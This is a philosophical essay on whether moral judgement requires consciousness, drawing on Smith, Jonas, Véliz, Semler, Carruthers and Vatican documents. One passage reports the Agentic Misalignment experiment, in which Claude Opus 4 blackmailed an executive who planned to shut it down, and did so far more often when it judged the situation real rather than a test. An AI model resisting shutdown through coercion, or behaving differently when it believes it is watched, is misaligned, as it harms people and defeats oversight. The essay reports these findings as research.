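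In the same passage, Weizenbaum makes the stronger claim that even when a computer reaches the correct decision, it does so on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept." He never quite explains what is wrong with the grounds. One possible explanation is in his 1972 article, quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), where he complained that no human is responsible any longer for the machine's output, so nobody has a basis for challenging it. A defendant can ask a human judge for reasons and appeal against them. This complaint is serious, but it is about explanation and responsibility, and it would be weaker if people could inspect the machine's reasons and an official had to defend them.

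Weizenbaum also gives an example that counts against treating consciousness as sufficient for judgement. He took it from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the American officials behind the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". Those officials were conscious, so a lack of conscious experience cannot explain their failure to judge.

R. J. Snell argues in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) that calculation can find the means to a goal somebody has already chosen, but cannot establish which goals are worth choosing. He compares a purely calculating thinker to an umpire who understands the physics of a ball in flight but has no idea what the game is for. He thinks people need a substantial account of the human good to judge well, and he recommends Aristotle's.

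Snell adds that a large language model "knows nothing about what ought to be." This is hard to accept, because such a model can explain Aristotle's account of the good better than most people can. Snell's objection would have to be that the model is not committed to what it explains.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made commitment central to his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same subject, he divides intelligence into two kinds. *Reckoning* is the calculation that computers excel at, whether they run old rule-based programs or neural networks. *Judgement* is dispassionate deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation at hand.

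On Smith's account, a reckoning system handles symbols that mean something to people but does not understand what they are about. A judging system knows that its symbols describe a world that exists apart from them. When the symbols do not match the world, it "defers" to the world.

In drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, Lucy Keer quotes Smith's example of a computer that receives a command to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it obeys, a trickster swaps the stick for another, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. The trickster might have fooled a person as well, but a person could understand what had gone wrong. The computer cannot even represent the mistake, because for it "the stick" is whatever is in the slot.

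Smith thinks that judgement takes commitment as well as the right representations. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, he says that computers don't "give a damn". Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains that the outcome of a calculation means nothing to the machine that performs it. One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. To judge is to hold one's ideas answerable to how the world is.
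2. A system does this only if it matters to the system whether its ideas are right.
3. Nothing matters to any computer that people have built or have plans to build.
4. So no such computer can judge.

Smith seems to use "matters" to mean something broader than feeling, so his account may not require consciousness. According to Schrier, Smith holds that all living creatures have some commitment to the world, because their mistakes can kill them. A bacterium that swims towards poison dies, yet few people think bacteria feel anything. If having something to lose is enough for commitment, commitment does not imply experience, and a machine could have it. Smith also says that his arguments do not exclude genuine artificial intelligence in theory.

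Smith does require much more than a bacterium has, including a grasp of the difference between appearance and reality and something like Aristotle's practical wisdom. But these sound like abilities, and the zombie ecologist would seem to have them. Someone could object that the zombie only acts as if it cared. Smith's text doesn't settle the matter, partly because he rejects the usual view that reason is detached and caring belongs entirely to emotion. Keer finds it hard to tell which parts of Smith's account describe a mechanism and which are placeholders for a future theory.

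Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's conception of judgement is highly idealised. Humans also fall short of it, as when an official signs her fortieth permit without reading it. Because many human decisions fail this standard, it cannot justify leaving all decisions to humans unless people at least meet it more often than the alternative does.

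### Smith's verdict after 2025

In 2019 Smith concluded that nothing in AI as people then conceived it came close to judgement. In 2021 Schrier added that no existing algorithm could even in principle balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage. Chatbots now routinely point out when a request makes no sense and refuse some requests on moral grounds.

Deferring to the world is a harder test for language models, which are known for stating falsehoods with confidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is partly due to scoring. On most tests a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers reward models for guessing. OpenAI illustrated this by comparing two of its own models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined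 52% and got 26% wrong. The newer model at least behaved more as though it recognised that what it could say might not be true.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, reports an experiment that bears on the distinction between appearance and reality. The researchers placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where emails revealed that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model often blackmailed the executive. In one version, the researchers instructed it to consider first whether the situation was real. It then used blackmail in 55% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in about 7% of those where its output described it as a test.

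The model distinguished a real situation from an imitation of one and acted as if it had something to lose, although a wise judge would not have behaved this way. This behaviour and the figures on guessing suggest that Smith was too pessimistic about what machines would do. It is less clear whether machines are committed to anything. The study by Betley and colleagues gives a reason for doubt, since a person who stopped being decent after 6,000 exercises in careless programming would not seem to have been very committed to decency.

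That doubt, however, is about how firm a model's commitments are. People differ in this too, and developers can measure it and try to improve it. Later models may meet Smith's requirement if it is for stable behaviour of this kind. If no behaviour could meet it, he would need to say what else commitment involves, and felt experience is the obvious candidate.

### Jonas on power and responsibility

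In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) starts from technology's effect on human action. He argues that earlier ethics assumed three things: human nature and the human condition do not change, people can readily work out what is good for them, and their actions do not reach very far. Rules about justice, charity and honesty between neighbours were adequate on those assumptions. Jonas thinks these rules still hold in daily life, but that a growing realm of collective action now overshadows it.

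Jonas argues that people are responsible for whatever they have the power to affect, which technology has extended to include the distant future. They therefore have a duty to seek knowledge that matches the reach of their actions. A government that could remove a mosquito species from a continent would have to learn far more than a farmer who drains a pond.

On its own, this duty calls for more calculation, because nobody can predict the spread of a gene drive over fifty years without a computer model. Jonas instead bases his case for judgement on his belief that people have lost their sense of what their power is for. Jonas (1984) describes a nihilism in which "near-omnipotence is paired with near-emptiness". His argument requires a being that can bear responsibility and ask which ends are worth pursuing. He may have assumed that only a conscious being could do either, but his argument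 from power to responsibility does not itself show this.

### The Vatican's argument

Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, grounds his ethics in a secular metaphysics. *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026, reaches similar conclusions from religious premises. In paragraphs 92 to 111, Leo argues that AI systems lack experience, a body and a moral conscience. He also argues that someone must be answerable for decisions, and that the values developers build into their systems should be open to public debate.

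*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments issued under Pope Francis, rejects the Turing test because it ignores how a machine produces its answers. Under that test, a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The note holds that human intelligence grows through a body and a personal history. On this view, people learn from experiences such as an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, whereas an AI system has only data, including other people's records of such experiences.

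The Vatican's main argument is that only a moral agent, which decides freely, follows its conscience and accepts the consequences, can properly set the ends of technology. Between a person and a machine, only the person is a moral agent, so people must set those ends. Consciousness matters to this argument because the note says that only a human can be self-aware enough to hear and follow the voice of conscience. Freedom is just as important. Francis said that a machine makes a technical choice, while human beings are capable of deciding in their hearts. Weizenbaum made nearly the same distinction but swapped the terms, using "deciding" for machines and "choosing" for people.

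The argument that a machine could never be a moral agent draws on theology. The Vatican teaches that God made human beings in his own image and gave them the task of caring for creation, that free will belongs to the soul, and that conscience draws people towards a supreme good. If all this is true, no advance in engineering could give a machine a conscience. A secular reader can accept that only moral agents should set the ends of technology and that present machines are not moral agents. But without the doctrine of the soul, the second claim covers only present machines, and someone would have to check it again as machines change. *Antiqua et Nova* itself says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

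A secular reader can judge the claim about learning from life by the evidence. Someone who has had malaria plausibly understands the disease in a way that no report conveys. But most officials who would approve a gene drive have never had malaria either, and they rely on what others have written about it.

The demand that someone answer for each decision does not depend on theology. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* asks that ultimate responsibility rest with human decision-makers, and that people who delegate a task to AI answer for the power they hand over. This requires a person to be accountable for the decision, but not necessarily to make it. Owners answer for damage their dogs do, and a company can pay compensation although it probably feels nothing. But as the Vatican acknowledges, it is hard to determine who is responsible when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its answer.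 The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that military robots, which are bound to make mistakes, should be able to understand human blame and respond to it. That might improve the robots, but it would not give victims anyone who could compensate them.

Leo's call for public debate about developers' values would still apply if the machines were conscious. *Antiqua et Nova* observes that products reflect the worldview of those who develop, own and regulate them, and that a few companies hold most of the power over AI. If a ministry used software to decide whether the loss of bats was serious, a developer might already have decided how much a bat matters compared with a child with malaria. The people who live there would have reason to want a say in that decision, whether or not the software was conscious.

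## Does moral judgement require felt experience?

Most arguments that machines only calculate do not depend on claims about felt experience. But some philosophers argue that moral judgement requires consciousness, because a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, act for moral reasons or understand what makes an act wrong, however good its answers are.

Most writers on this question discuss *moral agents*, beings that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. Being a moral agent takes more than the ability to judge, because it must also be fair to blame the agent for its actions. An argument about blame may therefore have no bearing on whether judgement requires felt experience.

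They also tend to be thinking of *sentience*, which *Artificial Persons* (2026) defines as experience that feels good or bad. A being that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient.

### Valuing without feeling

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines zombies that give to charity and betray their friends without feeling any pleasure or guilt. She thinks such creatures are conceivable and could do great good or harm, as hurricanes can, but she denies that they would be moral agents.

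Suppose a woman asks a machine to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the machine steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. In her view, a reason is something that matters to the person who acts on it. When people consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it would cause, and memories of similar feelings motivate them. A machine could store a list of "values" with a number beside each, but Véliz argues that "entities that do not feel cannot value" and therefore cannot act for moral reasons.

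Jen Semler (2025) disagrees. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* separates desires from the feelings that often come with them. A teacher may want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, without feeling a craving for it. On the most popular account of desire, wanting the marker means being in a state that, together with her beliefs, leads her to fetch it. Her deeper wish to share what she knows need not involve any feeling either. If so, a being without feelings could want other people to be well and act on that desire.

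A being without feelings might still have a motive to do right. Kantians think people can do something simply because it is right. Semler grants that feelings often motivate people, and that morality might be harder for them without feelings. But if only the prospect of pleasure or relief could move anyone, all action would ultimately be selfish, and most philosophers reject that theory.

This reply seems too quick. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs do not move people to act without passions. A follower of Hume can agree that people are often unselfish. A father who runs to a crying child may be moved by sympathy without seeking relief for himself. Semler's point about desire is stronger, because a being with desires but no feelings might meet Hume's condition. Véliz would have to say that such desires do not amount to valuing anything, and the disagreement would then be about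 whether valuing includes feeling by definition.

Véliz also argues from how algorithms behave. She says nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that a program which recruits poor people to worthless colleges cannot decide to quit. That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but chatbots now change their answers when users give them arguments, and they refuse some requests on moral grounds, which comes close to quitting. Her main argument doesn't depend on these claims about behaviour, because the zombies she imagines could behave in all these ways too.

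### Acting for a reason

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017) that robots cannot act for reasons because they lack consciousness. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, they conclude that only results matter in an ethics for robots, since robots are not moral agents. But people are moral agents, so it might still be wrong for them to build the robots. On this view, a program that advised on the gene drive should recommend whatever would turn out best, and the ministry might still do wrong by commissioning it.

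Semler replies that acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires and intentions, none of which has to feel like anything. Someone packing her passport for Zurich may use her belief that Switzerland is a country without any experience of believing it. The main theories define belief by what it represents, by the behaviour it explains or by its causes and effects. If a being believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, Semler sees no grounds for denying that it acted for a moral reason.

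Moral agents must also be *responsive* to moral reasons. Semler's example is a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the danger, treat it as a reason against going that way, and change his route because of it. If nobody had been there, he would have taken the quick route. People often notice suffering because it upsets them, but they can also read about it in a report. An adviser on the gene drive could notice that a trial village had not consented, count this against the release, and revise its advice if the village later agreed. The ministry could test for this ability by giving the adviser different facts and seeing whether its advice changed.

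Véliz thinks that an agent must also *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler answers that people sometimes decide against the stronger pull, and that fear or self-interest often pulls them the wrong way. If a woman had made a long series of sensible and flexible moral decisions, and it turned out that no feeling had influenced them, few people would conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

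But all the people in Semler's examples are conscious. Someone could accept that a particular belief or decision has no feeling in it, and still think that only a conscious being can have beliefs or make decisions. The philosopher John Searle, for example, held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could become conscious. Semler's examples show that a moral decision can occur without feeling, but not that the decision-maker could lack feelings altogether.

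In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems do not qualify as moral agents, that they have no mental states at all, and that their moral competence is minimal. She also argues that people who hand moral decisions to such systems do wrong even if the outputs are accurate, because they replace an action with mere behaviour. If she is right, a ministry that simply adopted a program's verdict on the mosquitoes would be at fault for that reason, however well things went, and not because the program lacked consciousness.

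### Red, pain and wrong

Raffaele Rodogno argues in "Robots and the Limits of Morality" (2016) that nobody can fully grasp the concept *morally wrong* without moral emotions. As Semler explains, Rodogno compares this concept with *red*. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from anything she touches. She can tell red things from green ones and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp why some colours seem calm or tiring, because those connections depend on how the colours look.

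Semler thinks this standard is too strict. She appeals to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about the world, including colour, but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers still disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees something red, but Semler points out that both sides assume she had the concept of red before she left the room. Rodogno's blind woman can likewise learn that blue calms people, and might work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red.

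Semler applies this to pain by distinguishing two concepts. People use the *first-person* concept when they recognise their own pain by how it feels, and the *third-person* concept when they think about someone else's. A nurse who asks a patient to rate his pain from one to ten is using the third-person concept. She treats pain as something that injuries cause, morphine relieves and the patient wants to stop. A being with only this concept could know that people want their pain to end, that it changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the being to know its obligations.

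The item most open to challenge is the knowledge that causing pain is bad. A being without feelings could learn this from people, much as a child learns that bishops move diagonally. But pain is plausibly bad because of how it feels. If so, a being that does not know how pain feels may know *that* it is bad without knowing what is bad about it.

Mary is also an imperfect model for such a being, because she has seen black, white and grey. She knows what seeing is like and lacks only the experience of colour. A being without any experience is more like someone blind from birth.

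### Knowing why an act is wrong

Himma says in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma accepts that these conditions do not mention consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to believe that they all presuppose it.

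It is easier to believe that free choice requires felt experience than that knowing right from wrong does. Véliz argues that a zombie's goals would not be its own, because it could not feel approval of them. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, finds it plausible that autonomy might entail phenomenal consciousness, but says that philosophers have neglected the connection. Knowing right from wrong, as Himma describes it, looks more like a set of skills. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat Himma's account as the standard view, yet they allow that a future machine could have a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness. They allow this even though they think that current systems lack the basic agency of a bacterium.

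Semler also treats moral understanding as a set of skills, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong and applying it to a similar case. She argues that experience contributes less to understanding than people suppose. Having been sad does not give someone an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that another person is one. People can also know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like.

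Véliz's answer to all these cases is that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has felt other pains. On this view, moral understanding requires *some* experience of pleasure and pain, which everybody in Semler's examples has had. Semler admits that nothing yet exists that understands morality without having any experience, so her claim is partly speculative. But she asks why a small amount of experience should make so much difference. It is hard to see, for example, how remembering a toothache would help someone understand exile.

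Véliz could reply that someone who has had a toothache knows what it is for anything to feel bad, and can then learn from descriptions that exile is much worse and lasts for years. A being that had never felt anything would lack this starting point. This seems to be the best version of the argument for the consciousness requirement, and Semler does not refute it. But it is unclear which decisions a being without feelings would get wrong.

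### Psychopathy and autism

Evidence about people who differ in empathy might help settle this. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from *affective empathy*, feeling some of it oneself. According to two papers by Adam Smith (2006 and 2009) that Semler cites, psychopaths have high cognitive and low affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse.

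The philosopher Elisa Aaltola (2014) concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy, the capacity to share what others feel. She bases this on the contrast between autistic people, who are moral agents although they find it hard to work out what others feel, and psychopaths, who work it out easily but treat people badly anyway. A being without experience could not have affective empathy, so if Aaltola is right, it could not be a moral agent.

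Jeanette Kennett (2002) had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. She described autistic people as lacking empathy but able to deliberate about morality, and inferred that moral agency does not require empathy. She and Aaltola therefore disagree about both the facts and what follows from them. Both also generalise about groups whose members vary widely.

The evidence from psychopathy has several explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality but not care about it, which would make them bad moral agents but still moral agents. Véliz prefers the philosopher Neil Levy's view that psychopaths do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and so are not fully responsible. Even if he is right, low affective empathy may not be the cause. Psychopaths also have trouble governing their own conduct rationally, which could make them less responsive to reasons of every kind.

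Because psychopaths are conscious, they cannot show what a being with no consciousness would lack. Their example could show that consciousness is not enough for morality, a point Véliz accepts. She suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, and cites a finding that the more pain they tolerate, the more callous they tend to be. That finding fits her theory, but a third trait, such as fearlessness, could make a person both callous and tolerant of pain.

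Even a clear result would mainly be about how people manage to be moral. To test whether moral judgement requires consciousness, researchers would need a being with excellent cognitive empathy, no feelings and no other impairment. A language model might one day meet these conditions, if anyone could establish that it felt nothing.

### Blame and the Extension Argument

Himma's most direct argument for the consciousness requirement is that praise and blame are rational responses only to beings that can feel states such as pride and shame. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, develops the point with an example in which someone blames a woman for what she did. She agrees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but feels nothing. Bernáth thinks the person who blamed her would wonder whether doing so had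 any point. If the purpose of blame is to produce guilt or shame, it is inappropriate to blame a being that can feel neither.

Semler accepts that some ways of praising and blaming would be out of place with such a being. But it could still knowingly do wrong, explain why the act was wrong, and offer to compensate the victim. She uses this to answer the charge that she has weakened the idea of moral agency. She concedes that she will not convince people who treat emotions as central to responsibility, as P. F. Strawson did in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962).

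The woman in Bernáth's example does nearly everything that blame could lead a wrongdoer to do, except suffer. Victims of a serious wrong may reasonably want the wrongdoer to feel remorse, but that desire does not show that she judged badly or failed to understand what she had done.

Bernáth's main target is what he calls the *Extension Argument*, which extends responsibility from people to machines. He finds it in the work of Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. Slightly simplified, it runs:

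1. Felt experience has no effect on what anyone does, so it makes no difference to responsibility that people have it and advanced machines do not.
2. If there is no relevant difference, people should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by asking whether doing so has good results.
3. Holding machines responsible might turn out to have good results.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good results overall, beings of that kind *are* responsible.
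5. So machines without experience might turn out to be responsible.

Bernáth objects that defending all the premises requires incompatible attitudes to moral conviction. Premise 1 relies on science to overrule the widespread conviction that experience matters to responsibility, but premises 2 and 4 depend on more disputed moral convictions. If moral convictions are unreliable, premises 2 and 4 lose their support. If they are generally reliable, only very strong scientific evidence could overrule one of them, and Bernáth denies that the evidence is that strong.

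He gives the example of hitting one's finger with a hammer. It seems about as obvious that the pain helps make one pull the hand away as that the pain exists. Someone who denies that the pain has this effect because physics does not mention it should, by the same reasoning, deny that the pain exists. If nobody ever felt anything, it would be hard to say what made one result better than another. Bernáth also doubts that anyone could find out whether premise 3 is true, since philosophers cannot even agree whether holding *people* responsible does more good than harm.

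These objections are convincing. Premise 4 is especially hard to believe, because it could be useful to blame an innocent person. But Semler uses none of the premises. She can accept that pain makes people pull their hands away, since she claims only that a being could respond to moral reasons without pain. Bernáth therefore refutes one argument for responsible machines, but not hers. He also suggests a different argument, based on Strawson. If people came to blame machines spontaneously, that practice might itself make the machines responsible. But he suspects people might have to see the machines as conscious before they could blame them this way.

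In a footnote, Bernáth concedes that a machine that doesn't understand why moral rules are good might still follow them properly and reach good decisions in complicated situations. His arguments therefore count against holding a machine responsible for its advice on the gene drive, but not against taking that advice.

### Does the zombie argument assume its conclusion?

Semler supports several of her claims with a thought experiment about a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no conscious experience. It would therefore use moral concepts as people do, and if it harmed someone, it could explain why the act was wrong. She asks why it should matter that the zombie has never felt harm itself.

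Dennett would answer that there could be no such zombie, because anything with all of a person's capacities would be conscious. Semler could replace the zombie with a robot that has only the capacities a moral agent needs. But she also says that moral agency plainly requires access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and action. If Dennett is right that experience is just a rich form of such capacities, every moral agent might have experience. The consciousness requirement would then be true, but it would exclude no machine that had the other capacities. Semler's conclusion therefore assumes that a being could have all the capacities of a moral agent without experience, which Dennett denies.

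Véliz does think zombies are conceivable, but the conclusions she and Semler draw from them depend on what each already assumes about moral concepts. Semler infers that the zombie has moral concepts from the fact that it uses them correctly, and she openly adopts an account on which having a concept does not involve experience. Véliz assumes that a being cannot understand what it means to inflict pain unless it has felt pain.

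Semler also suggests that defenders of the requirement now have the burden of proof. This is not obvious, since she says that the requirement has strong intuitive appeal. Other philosophers have continued to defend it. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, gives ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific reasons against Levy's claim that responsibility needs only access consciousness. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI system can reason about morality without experience, but leaves open whether full moral agency requires it.

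### An adviser who has never suffered

Suppose that the ministry deciding on the gene drive consults an adviser that has no felt experience. It has read all the trial data and every written account of malaria. It knows that an attack often brings violent shivering, then high fever, then drenching sweat. It also knows how many children die, what their parents say about it years later, and which villages object to outsiders altering the local wildlife.

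Like Mary before she leaves her room, the adviser doesn't know what the shivering feels like, or what it is like to be afraid for a sick child. It also lacks the similar experience that Mary has to start from, so it doesn't know what it is for anything to feel bad. Testimony could not give it this knowledge. A patient can tell the adviser what caused her pain, how long it lasted and what she would have given to stop it, but she cannot put the feeling itself into words for a listener who has never felt anything.

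The decision may not require that knowledge. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is "that (and perhaps how much) someone was hurt", and not exactly what the hurt feels like. The ministry does need to know how much, because it has to weigh millions of fevers against the possible loss of a species. It can learn this from testimony, since someone who has had both malaria and a broken leg can say which was worse. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease, had about 30,000 people compare descriptions of different conditions and say which person was healthier, then used their answers to derive a weight for each condition. These weights measure loss of health, which is not quite the same as suffering, but the adviser could use them as well as any official could.

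Testimony is less useful for harms that nobody has lived through. Suppose the release succeeded and some villagers later felt guilty about agreeing to an extinction. An official might foresee this by imagining herself in their place. The adviser would have to infer it from what people have said about similar cases. That could put it at a disadvantage, but imagination is not very reliable either. Healthy people, for example, tend to expect life with a disability to be worse than disabled people say it is.

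Some of those affected cannot testify. If bats went hungry because the mosquitoes had disappeared, the official and the adviser would both have to rely on external evidence. Nagel chose the bat as his example because its experience is so hard for people to imagine. The official has at least been hungry, which may help her take the bats' hunger seriously, but she can't learn from it how many bats would starve or how much they would suffer.

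The adviser might also know how much people suffer and give that suffering no weight. Véliz would expect this of a being to which nothing matters. But this is a question about the adviser's aims, and the ministry could investigate it by checking whether the advice changes when the expected suffering changes. The ministry would be sensible to check officials in the same way, since people who feel much for their own children may feel little for strangers.

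On the evidence so far, moral judgement requires that somebody has suffered, but it may not have to be the person who weighs the reasons. The adviser knows how bad malaria is from people who have had it or have watched it kill a child. If nobody had ever felt anything, this testimony would not exist and malaria would not matter morally. Whoever makes the decision therefore has a reason to ask the people who live with the disease.

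Even so, people may have grounds to want a decision-maker who can feel. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that humans should make some moral decisions even if a machine without experience is a genuine moral agent and judges just as well. Such a machine has no emotions, and nobody can wrong it. Semler thinks this matters where a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility. A minister who approved a disastrous release might feel remorse for years, which the machine could not. Some of the people affected might want whoever decides to be able to feel that remorse, even if the decision would have been the same.

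## How much of human judgement is conscious, and does the conscious part improve decisions?

A minister who feels remorse over a disastrous release is conscious, but her decision to approve it may not have been. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that human judgements and decisions are never conscious. If he is right, a rule that only conscious judgements may guide technology would exclude people as well as machines.

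### Carruthers on unconscious verdicts

Carruthers accepts that people have a stream of consciousness, in which they picture things and talk to themselves silently. But in an interview with Steve Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, he distinguishes this stream from thoughts in a stricter sense, such as judgements, decisions and goals. A mental picture of a dead bat has a look, and the silent words "too many bats died" have a sound, but the judgement that too many bats died has neither. A person can still hold that judgement while thinking about something else.

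His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mental state is conscious only if it enters working memory, where many of the mind's other systems can use it, or if the person knows about it without interpreting herself.
2. Working memory holds only sensory material, such as images and inner speech.
3. Judgements and decisions are not sensory, so they never enter working memory.
4. People find out about their own judgements and decisions only by interpreting sensory material.
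5. So judgements and decisions are never conscious.

The first premise combines the two most common approaches to consciousness. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene developed, holds that conscious states are those the brain broadcasts to its many specialised systems. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the person is aware of being in it. Carruthers thinks his conclusion follows from either approach.

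An official who finishes a long file on the gene drive might hear herself think "we should approve this." On Carruthers's account, that sentence is conscious, but it is not her decision. An unconscious decision may have produced it, and she then interprets it much as she would if a colleague had said it aloud. She does this so quickly that it seems to her that she knows her decision directly.

Carruthers calls this the "illusion of immediacy" and suspects it is useful. When a colleague offers to help, it is hard enough to tell whether he means it without also asking whether he is mistaken about his own intentions. People therefore assume that others know their own minds, and they assume the same about themselves.

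Carruthers also set out the theory in a post on OUPblog, where a reader objected that his own decision to write a comment seemed conscious. The reader had told his wife about the decision, remembered it the next day and felt some pride in it. Carruthers answered that the decision had these effects only through something sensory, such as a sentence in inner speech, and that a state has to be *immediately* available to count as conscious. They agreed that information about the decision had become available to the reader, so they disagreed partly about how directly a state must be available to be conscious.

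### Reports of thoughts that people did not have

Carruthers's main evidence is *confabulation*, in which people sincerely give a false account of their own minds. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts*, he describes experiments in which students write in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some sign a form stating they do so freely, while the researchers lead the others to feel they have little choice. Afterwards, the students who signed the form report much weaker opposition to higher fees, and a few may even support them. The others report the same views as before, although their essays are just as well argued.

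Carruthers thinks the students who freely argued for something harmful feel bad about doing so, and feel better once they have said they don't much mind what they argued for. Students in these experiments use the first chance they get to feel better. If the researchers first ask how important the issue is, students call it unimportant and then report their original opinion.

If the students had direct access to their beliefs, they would notice that they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse. Carruthers thinks it unlikely that they really changed their minds, because the change appears only when they get the chance to express it.

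Other experiments concern decisions to act. Joshua Shepherd's *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* examines two that Carruthers relies on. In the first, Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) asked people to choose which index finger to move when they heard a click, and sent a magnetic pulse into the brain at the same moment. When the pulse reached the area that controls movement, 80% of those who moved within a fifth of a second moved the finger on the side opposite the pulse. They were unaware that the pulse had influenced them.

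Wegner and Wheatley (1999) had two people move a cursor together across a screen of small pictures and stop it every half minute or so. One of them was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes forced the stop. The other heard the name of the pictured object through headphones, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they had intended to stop there. For forced stops, which the participants had not caused, the average rating was about 44 when they heard the word thirty seconds before the stop and about 60 when they heard it five seconds before.

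Shepherd finds both experiments weak. People who took longer than a fifth of a second to move a finger showed no bias, and in those who moved faster, the pulse may only have swayed a choice they had nearly made. In the cursor experiment, people gave an average rating of only 56 even when nobody forced the stop, so they seem to have been unsure throughout whether they had decided anything.

Shepherd also argues that people can be wrong about their reasons and still be aware of their decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the pair on the right by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. Shepherd compares them to a father who gives the last ice cream to his daughter because he pictures her delight, and then insists that she deserved it most. The father is wrong about his reasons and unaware of his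 favouritism, but he may still have consciously decided to give her the ice cream.

A commentator on Carruthers's essay adds that defenders of self-knowledge have always accepted that people sometimes deceive themselves. To refute them, Carruthers has to show that people know their own thoughts no better than they know other people's, and examples of error don't establish that, however many he collects.

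These replies seem right about the theory, but the stockings experiment still raises a worry about public decisions. Weizenbaum complained that nobody could challenge a computer's grounds for a verdict. An official can state her grounds, but she may be as wrong about what caused her decision as people were about why they chose their stockings. An appeal court can still test whether her stated reasons are good without knowing whether they caused her decision.

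### Does the verdict itself have to be conscious?

Carruthers's second argument is that a real decision leads to action without further reasoning about what to do, and a conscious sentence such as "I'm leaving" can't do this by itself. He thinks that before the speaker gets up, her mind must unconsciously conclude that she has decided to leave, and combine this with a standing desire to do what she has decided. The conscious sentence contributes to her leaving, but the decision comes later.

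Shepherd replies that these extra steps are unnecessary. On the leading accounts, an intention is already a commitment to act. Someone who consciously assents to a plan to go home therefore forms an intention by assenting and needs no further desire to carry it out.

Shepherd also considers what would follow if Carruthers were right. Suppose a man on a couch thinks "sounds good" about a plan to get up in five seconds, and this makes it 90% likely that unconscious processes will form the intention to get up. Shepherd thinks it would be reasonable to call the whole process a conscious decision, because the conscious assent reliably starts it. He argues only that Carruthers fails to rule out conscious decisions, and says he has not shown that people ever make them.

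Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, disputes a different step. He grants for the sake of argument that people know their own judgements only by interpretation, but denies that this makes the judgements unconscious. The part of the mind that interprets may receive everything the brain broadcasts but be able to use only some of it.

Peters also points out that beliefs combine freely in reasoning, which suggests that they are widely available. Carruthers answers that they combine only through images and inner speech, which the mind then has to interpret. If so, people who find it hard to work out what others are thinking should also find it hard to draw inferences, and Peters cites studies of autistic people as evidence against this.

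The question is still open, but the consciousness requirement doesn't depend on the answer. It requires the judge to be a conscious being, as every human judge is, so Carruthers could accept it. But its defenders would then have to explain why the judge's experience matters if the verdict forms unconsciously.

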